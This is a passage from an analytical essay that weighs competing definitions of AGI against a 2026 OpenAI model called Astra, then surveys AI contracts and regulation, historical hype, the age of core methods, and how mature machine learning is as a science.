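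Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of office automation. Nobody had directly tested it on several other abilities that researchers had proposed as part of general intelligence. The AGI Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A stronger OpenAI model had produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check.

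One of the tests came from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks at odds of 10 to 1. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if AI cannot do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it can. Seven are tasks for a capable person or a professional:

- follow the plot of a new film;
- answer questions about a new novel;
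- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- write short biographies without inventing anything;
- write legal briefs without inventing cases;
- produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert;
- translate ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

For the other three, a machine must write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, or make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.

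Marcus thought that Astra met one or two of the ten, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned summary of the dispute. Translating proofs is the clearest case. Video games might be a second, given how quickly Astra learned those in ARC-AGI-3, though most commercial games are far more complicated.

Forrester, a consultancy, objected that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The scoring supports this objection, because a system that does all seven ordinary tasks still needs one of the three prizes to reach eight. Nearly everyone alive would fail. Success would be strong evidence of general ability, as Marcus and Brundage intended, but failure would be little evidence that a system falls short of the human level.

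### The same evidence under other definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra did not meet this definition in September, and no public model had met it by November. Fable 5.2 fell short of professional standard on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the charter requires systems to *outperform* people at most work, much of which is physical. Rebecca Johnson criticises the definition for containing a value judgement, since wages and institutions determine what is economically valuable. For example, widespread wage cuts for programmers could leave systems further from meeting the definition even if the systems had not changed.

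DeepMind's definition has grades. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* rates a system by how it compares with people who have the relevant skill, and keeps this rating apart from the range of tasks:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
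| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Watson, IBM's quiz program | None |
| Expert | Top 10 percent | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | Top 1 percent | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None |

A level below these, "No AI", covers things like calculators. The "Competent" row is closest to what most people have meant by AGI. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores would not show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because available benchmarks do not test all of them.

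To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the median on most non-physical cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Astra surely does so if the tasks are examinations, programming exercises and unfamiliar puzzles, but not if they are week-long professional projects. DeepMind's researchers never specified which tasks to include, so rating Astra "Competent" is defensible, but nobody can demonstrate that the rating is correct.

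Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues, Marcus among them, did fix a list. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, following a long-established theory in psychology, and gives each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
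| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Much of Chen and colleagues' evidence came from those three areas. Weighting all the areas equally is arbitrary, since few people would think speed as important to intelligence as reasoning. But the zero for long-term memory matters under any weighting. An assistant that could do everything else but remembered nothing from one day to the next would be like a gifted colleague with amnesia. A harness that saves notes partly makes up for this, although Hendrycks and colleagues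 think such workarounds hide the gap.

Astra came out a year after GPT-5 and is much better at reasoning about new problems, so its total would presumably be higher. Whether it would come close to 100 depends mainly on memory and the senses, which the tests at its launch hardly covered.

| Definition | Whom it compares the system with | Verdict on the best public models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
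| Chen and colleagues | An individual person | Met |
| *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, "Competent" | The median skilled adult, on most non-physical tasks | Depends on the list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, on each of ten abilities | Not met by GPT-5; unlikely since, because of memory |
| OpenAI's charter | The workforce | Not met |
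| Marcus and Brundage | Professionals and prizewinners | Not met by Astra, in Marcus's view |

Brockman and his critics could therefore agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Altman had partly conceded this in 2024. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that two people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived.

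### Contracts and the law

For some years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI's early agreements gave Microsoft, its largest investor, rights to its technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, mention a leaked agreement in which the two companies used a more definite test: whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. That test has little to do with generality, since a narrow program that was very good at placing advertisements might pass it and a general system that its owner gave away would fail.

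The companies changed the terms on 28 October 2025. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* explains that a panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to later models, including "post-AGI" ones, until 2032. By the time of Astra's launch, a declaration no longer had any contractual force, so Brockman could welcome everybody to the AGI era without consequences for either company. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, as Siegler relates.

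The AGI label also did not change what governments required. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review of new models was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release.

The European Union's AI Act does regulate generality, but by a much lower standard. It covers any "general-purpose AI model", defined as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not mention intelligence or human ability. In 2025 the European Commission added a rule of thumb that a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The developer of such a model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10²⁵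 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

AlphaZero's chess network would fall outside the definition no matter how well it played. GPT-3, trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would exceed the Commission's first threshold, although it could not reliably add four-digit numbers.

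## What the cases show about hype and the field's maturity

AlexNet, AlphaZero, GPT-3 and the reasoning models each combined old parts with at least one recent one. All four rely on artificial neurons (1943) and gradient descent (1847), so the table omits them and lists the oldest and newest of the other essential parts.

| System | Oldest part | Newest part | What was new | How general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
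| AlexNet, 2012 | Rectified units, 1969 | Dropout, 2012 | Scale and accuracy | One task with 1,000 labels; people could retrain it for others |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Learning from self-play, 1959 | Training a network to match its own search, 2017 | The training loop; superhuman play without human games | One method for three games, with a separate network for each |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Predicting text from statistics, 1948 | The transformer, 2017 | Scale; learning from examples in the prompt | Many tasks in text with one network |
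| Reasoning models, from 2024 | Predicting text from statistics, 1948 | Written-out reasoning, 2022 | Large-scale training on checkable answers; proofs of open problems | Many tasks, with the clearest gains where a program can check the answer |

DeepSeek's GRPO (2024) is newer than anything in the last row, but it is not essential, because PPO, a method from 2017, can do much the same job using more memory and compute.

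Across the four systems, the oldest part was on average 62 years old when the system appeared, and the newest was about one year old. A writer can therefore make the same systems look old or new by choosing which age to cite.

How new a system's parts were had little to do with how general the system was. AlphaZero's training loop was the most original design in the table, yet each network it produced could play only one game. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but could do far more kinds of tasks than AlexNet or AlphaZero.

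The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that fold proteins, play chess or translate are separate and purpose-built, she writes, and giving them one name creates the illusion of a single flexible machine. Her description fits AlexNet and AlphaZero well. It fits language models, which she also lists, less well, because GPT-3 used one set of weights to translate, add and answer trivia questions.

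Bender distinguishes a system that works on new data, an algorithm that people can train for different tasks, and a machine that learns as flexibly as a person. AlphaZero is a clear case of the second. GPT-3 falls somewhere between the second and the third, and she has no category for that.

### Dating the breakthroughs

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist, tried to quantify the recombination claim in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016). For six well-publicised advances, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm had been published and the main dataset released.

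| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Recorded newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| Watson, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
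| GoogLeNet, an image classifier, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross concluded that a lack of data might have held AI back, while the algorithms often lay unused in the literature.

Six cases chosen by one author prove little. The list has no column for computing power, although Deep Blue's 480 chips surely contributed more to its victory than the grandmaster games did. It also leaves out datasets that led to no breakthrough, so it can't show whether a new dataset usually leads to one.

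Wissner-Gross also dated the algorithms and the datasets differently. By his own account, five of the six algorithms were variants of the methods whose ages he gives. Q-learning dates from 1992, but DeepMind only worked out how to combine it with a deep network for Atari games in 2013. Using the later date would cut the gap from 23 years to two. But he dated Google's text by its newest version, although linguists had been compiling collections of text for computers since the 1960s.

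Some of the gaps are short because of how researchers use datasets. ImageNet and the Atari games were tests as well as training material, so programs could set records on them only after they were available as tests. Researchers also replace a test once programs master it, so recent records are usually set on recent tests.

Two of the later systems break the pattern. AlphaZero learned from the rules alone and had no dataset. GPT-3's central algorithm was three years old, while Common Crawl, one source of its training data, had been collecting web pages since 2008. OpenAI used only pages from 2016 to 2019, so the result again depends on which date one picks for the dataset.

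Unlike most people who stress the age of the methods, Wissner-Gross was optimistic. He suggested that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might soon let machines write long creative works, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test. GPT-4 did well on many exams in 2023, and GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test in 2025. Both models came after the transformer, which did not exist when he wrote, and used far more computing power. His forecast of the abilities was therefore more accurate than his suggestion that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough to produce them.

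### Three other arguments from old parts

The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche gave a more theoretical argument in 2018. Older AI programs represented knowledge about the world and reasoned with it, whereas a neural network fits a function to examples, much as one fits a line to measurements. Researchers had known for decades that networks could represent almost any function. Darwiche argued that they had now discovered that some tasks, such as recognising speech or objects, require only functions simple enough to learn with the available data and computers. He added that people had lowered their standards. Early researchers wanted a translation program to understand the text, but someone reading a foreign web page is happy with the gist.

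This explains better than a list of dates why an old method can suddenly succeed. But we can't tell from it where the successes will stop, as Darwiche acknowledged. For example, he left open whether a learned function could play Go competitively without search. By the time his article appeared, AlphaGo Zero's network had come close to doing so, although its training had relied on search.

In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), the AI researcher Jack Morris reduces the field's recent history to four breakthroughs: deep networks, transformers, training on human feedback, and reasoning. He argues that the mechanisms behind all four arguably existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough opened up a new source of data. These were, in order, ImageNet, the text of the web, people's ratings, and automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. He suggests that researchers might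 have managed without the transformer, using LSTMs or something else. As evidence, he cites a state-space model, a language model with a different design, that did about as well as a transformer on the same data after a year or so of adjustments.

The state-space model shows that the transformer is not the only design that works. But it is also recent, so it is poor evidence that a design from the 1990s would have been good enough. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much computing power. Morris writes that transformers "unlocked" the text of the web. Much of that text existed before 2017, so by his own account a method had been missing. His fourth source is "data" only in a loose sense, because a checker contains no examples and only grades what the model produces.

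Morris has a better case when he says that researchers undervalue data, since Patel and Han measured larger gains from better datasets than from changes to the transformer. His forecast has done less well so far. He expected the next major advance to come from a new source of data, perhaps video or robots, rather than from better reinforcement learning. As far as developers have disclosed, the mathematical proofs of 2026 came from further work on reasoning models.

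Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory produced DanNet, is mainly concerned with credit. He has argued for years that prizes and popular histories overlook the people who had the ideas first. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were training networks with several layers in Ukraine in 1965, and the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the method now called backpropagation in 1970. Schmidhuber also traces a simplified form of the transformer to his own 1991 work, in which one network learned to change another's weights.

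These historical points are largely sound. The 1991 design performs much the same calculation as attention without the softmax, and the Kimi models' fixed-size running summary belongs to the same family. But who deserves credit for attention is a separate question from what made the later systems work. Vaswani and colleagues still had to discover that a network could do without recurrence.

Almost any method has a precursor. James Gleick's *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters* (2025) traces today's chatbots to an experiment Shannon carried out in 1950. One could equally trace them to 1913, when the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov counted how often vowels and consonants followed each other in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Knowing about either man's work would not have helped anyone predict what GPT-3 could do.

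### Hype since 1958

People have oversold new methods in AI since the field began. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. According to The Conversation, the *New York Times* cited the Navy as saying that the perceptron would lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". At the demonstration, a computer simulating the perceptron learned in 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

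A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights has limits that one can prove in a few lines. Given two inputs, it calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers yes if the total is above a threshold t. Suppose it should answer yes when exactly one input is 1:

- For (0, 0) the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so t is at least 0.
- For (1, 0) and (0, 1) the answer should be yes, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t.
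- For (1, 1) the total is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this and many related results in 1969. A network with one more layer can solve the problem, but few researchers then knew how to train one.

Funding fell for other reasons too. Bender connects the American cuts with the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation, and the British ones with a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Both described great enthusiasm and disappointing results. Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at each step has 100 possible sequences after two steps and 10 billion after ten, so a method that works on a toy problem may be impractical on a real one. He was right about the programs of his day, though AlphaGo later got around the problem in Go by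 learning which moves to examine.

The next boom, in expert systems, produced more practical results. By 1986 one of these systems, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Companies sold special computers to run expert systems, and "shells" that customers filled with their own rules. But the rules failed on cases their writers had not foreseen, and they were expensive to keep up to date. The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter in a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), cites the historian Thomas Haigh, who blames a bursting "bubble of hype" for the loss of funding that followed.

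The perceptron and the expert systems both worked. The hype came from basing broad forecasts on narrow successes. For example, a machine's ability to sort marked cards was not evidence that its successors would walk. Such forecasts can do harm even when the technology is real. The AAAI chapter mentions social scientists who studied new occupations for truck drivers because they expected self-driving trucks, which did not arrive on schedule.

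A forecast can also be hype without being impossible. Machines now talk, see and write, and some walk, with the help of networks descended from Rosenblatt's. But the Navy was wrong to expect these abilities from the perceptron itself, and it expected them decades too early.

The consultancy Gartner's well-known curve shows expectations of a technology rising to a peak, crashing and partly recovering. According to the AAAI chapter, Gartner judged in November 2024 that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. Two years later, generative AI systems were proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. The curve may reflect investors' moods, but it does not predict what the technology will be able to do.

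### When old parts looked like a limit

The writer and programmer James Somers made the opposite error, though cautiously. In MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), he reasoned that AI was now deep learning, that deep learning was backpropagation, and that backpropagation was more than 30 years old. He suggested that this might be the end of a revolution rather than the beginning, and that progress might level off if researchers had already got nearly everything they could out of backpropagation.

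Somers based his doubts on real faults in the systems of 2017 as well as on the method's age. One program captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. A network might need 40 million pictures to learn to recognise a hot dog, whereas a two-year-old needs to see only one.

The article appeared on 29 September 2017. Vaswani and colleagues had introduced the transformer in June, and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October. Both systems use backpropagation, as do GPT-3 and the reasoning models.

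Somers also described a new idea that Hinton was working on, called "capsules", which were groups of units meant to recognise an object from any viewpoint. They had not yet improved results much, but Hinton was sure that the theory "just has to be right". Capsules never became a standard part of leading systems, while the older idea in the article remained successful.

In the other cases too, a method's age predicted neither its limits nor its success. The perceptron was new when it was shown to have a provable limit. Convolutional networks were more than 20 years old when they became the dominant method for image recognition, and the LSTM was 20 when the transformer began to replace it. How far a method can go depends on how it responds to more data and computing power, and on which other methods people combine it with. In 2017, researchers at Baidu were already measuring how error fell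 as networks and datasets grew. Their curves would have been a better basis for a forecast than the date of the backpropagation paper.

Somers later became much more impressed. *Open Mind* (Somers, 2025), an essay for *The New Yorker*, makes the case that AI is thinking. According to Cal Newport's *When it Comes to AI*, Somers takes thinking to mean using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen, and finds that language models do something similar. This definition leaves out inner experience, and the subtitle of *Open Mind* states that ChatGPT has none.

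### What researchers thought in 2025

The AAAI also surveyed 475 people for its report. Most were academics (67 percent), another 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students (AAAI, 2025). Only 36 percent of respondents, or about 170 people, answered the questions on hype, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to answer. Of those who did, 79 percent disagreed that the public perception of AI's abilities matched reality, and 74 percent thought that hype was driving the direction of research.

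Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* also reported that 76 percent considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up large language models would produce AGI. The survey's wording was broader, referring to scaling up "current AI approaches". Because the questions on each topic were optional, the figure may describe fewer people than the full 475.

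Events since then have not settled the question. Developers have scaled up their models, but they have also used much more reinforcement learning to train them and given them more tools, and people still disagree about what would count as AGI. The survey is better evidence of how sceptical academics were in early 2025 than of what would happen.

### Standard parts and predictable results

People who call a field mature may mean that its engineers have agreed on standard parts, that they can predict results, that its experiments are reliable, or that a theory explains why its methods work. Machine learning does well on the first and progressively worse on the others.

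| Sign of maturity | Score in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard parts | High |
| Predictable results | High for training loss, low for particular abilities |
| Sound experimental practice | Mixed |
| Explanatory theory | Low, with some early successes |

Most leading language models use attention layers, learn by a form of gradient descent, and have similar stages of training. In retests, few proposed changes to the transformer improved it, as one would expect of a design that many people have already refined.

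But researchers can standardise on tools that later disappoint them, as they did with expert-system shells. Darwiche warned that success can put pressure on a research community to neglect alternatives. Many respondents to the AAAI survey did not regard the standard parts as settled. About 73 percent called research into new network designs important for making AI more factual. About 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit logic and rules. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against that second opinion, although Lean, the program that checked many of them, is symbolic.

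Scaling laws have made a model's final loss highly predictable. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Forecasts of what a model will be able to do are much less reliable. For example, ARC-AGI-3's designers wrongly predicted that AI systems that could solve its games would still need more actions than people do.

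Benchmarks are a partly reliable guide to how models will do on new problems. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an experiment in which researchers retrained the main networks of the ImageNet years on a different collection of images, called ImageNot. The networks ranked in the same order as before. Accuracy scores, however, do not generally carry over, even to a similar dataset. An engineer can therefore often predict which of two designs will do better on a new problem, but not how well either will do.

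### Experimental practice

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised papers in their field for presenting guesses as explanations, using mathematics to impress, and crediting new designs with gains that had come from careful tuning. The possible causes they named were the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards for short-term success.

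Retests as recent as 2025 confirmed the complaint about tuning. In the AAAI survey, 75 percent of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was slowing research, and only 8 percent disagreed. Forty percent said the biggest obstacle was a lack of suitable methods, 26 percent chose the difficulty of seeing inside the systems, and 18 percent chose the cost and time. Thirty percent of respondents spent more than 30 percent of their working time on evaluation, so neglect alone cannot explain the lack of rigour.

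The field also has better practices. Independent groups now rebuild each other's methods, and some benchmark organisers keep their test questions private. In mathematics, Lean can check the results. But outsiders can't repeat most of the experiments behind the leading models, because the companies keep the details secret and few others could afford to run them.

### Alchemy and theory

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, called machine learning "alchemy" while accepting a prize at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) summarises his argument. Alchemists made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Machine learning also worked, Rahimi said, but researchers often could not explain why. This worried him because such systems were beginning to affect healthcare and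 elections. *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (Bownds, 2018) quotes a similar complaint from Chollet, that people relied on "folklore and magic spells".

LeCun replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, and argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. He also blamed attitudes like Rahimi's for the years when most researchers abandoned neural networks because nobody could prove that training would succeed. He compared using only methods one understands to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

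LeCun's history is selective. He wrote, correctly, that radio preceded information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his equations in the 1860s, before anyone produced them deliberately. Alan Turing likewise described a universal computing machine in 1936, before engineers built one. LeCun's own field supports him better, because AlexNet worked without a theory that explained why, and researchers who insisted on having one first would have missed it.

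Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) argues that when trying to understand a subject, it makes sense to start with the simplest cases and work outwards. Rahimi soon explained that by rigour he meant "simple experiments, simple theorems", which LeCun could largely accept. LeCun doubted only that anyone would find simple theorems specific to neural networks.

Batch normalisation, one of Rahimi's examples, rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Its inventors thought that it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs steady. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made these distributions unsteady by adding random noise after the rescaling, and the network still trained about as well. The accepted explanation of why the technique works was therefore probably wrong.

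Bender goes further, holding that developers' claims about what their models can do are unsupported without a theory of how the models produce the right outputs. This seems too strict. Doctors had known for some 70 years that aspirin relieved pain when John Vane explained how in 1971. Her objection is more persuasive when developers infer a general ability such as "reasoning" from a high score on a particular test, since a theory might show whether the ability extends beyond the test.

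Eight years after the dispute, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still called researchers' understanding "primitive" and said that theory played little part in everyday practice. But it argues that a theory, which it calls learning mechanics, is emerging. Like the physics of gases, this theory would describe averages over a whole network instead of following every weight.

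Some of its results come from networks simple enough to solve exactly. Take two weights, a and b, one after the other, so that an input x produces the output abx. Training should bring their product, u = ab, to a target s, which is the size of some pattern in the data. If both weights start out small and equal, and gradient descent takes very small steps to reduce the squared error, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

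Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Starting from u = 0.001, a pattern of size 4 is half learned at time 1.0 and a pattern of size 1 at time 3.5, so the larger pattern is learned first. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks behave similarly and often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

Theory has also produced a practical tool. When engineers widen a network, the best learning rate usually changes, so they cannot reuse a small model's. Theorists studied what happens as the width n of each layer grows without limit. The features the network detects barely change during training if the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the network keeps learning new features if those weights shrink in proportion to 1/n. Rules based on the 1/n scaling let engineers choose a learning rate on a small model and use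 it on a much larger one.

These results do not yet form a general theory. Simon and colleagues want one that starts from first principles and describes a network's training, inner workings and final weights together. The exact solutions cover only simplified networks, and no common framework yet unifies the more realistic ones. Even a complete learning mechanics would leave part of Rahimi's worry unanswered, because a hospital may need to know why a system gave one patient a particular diagnosis. Simon and colleagues leave such questions mainly to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute, which they compare to biology.
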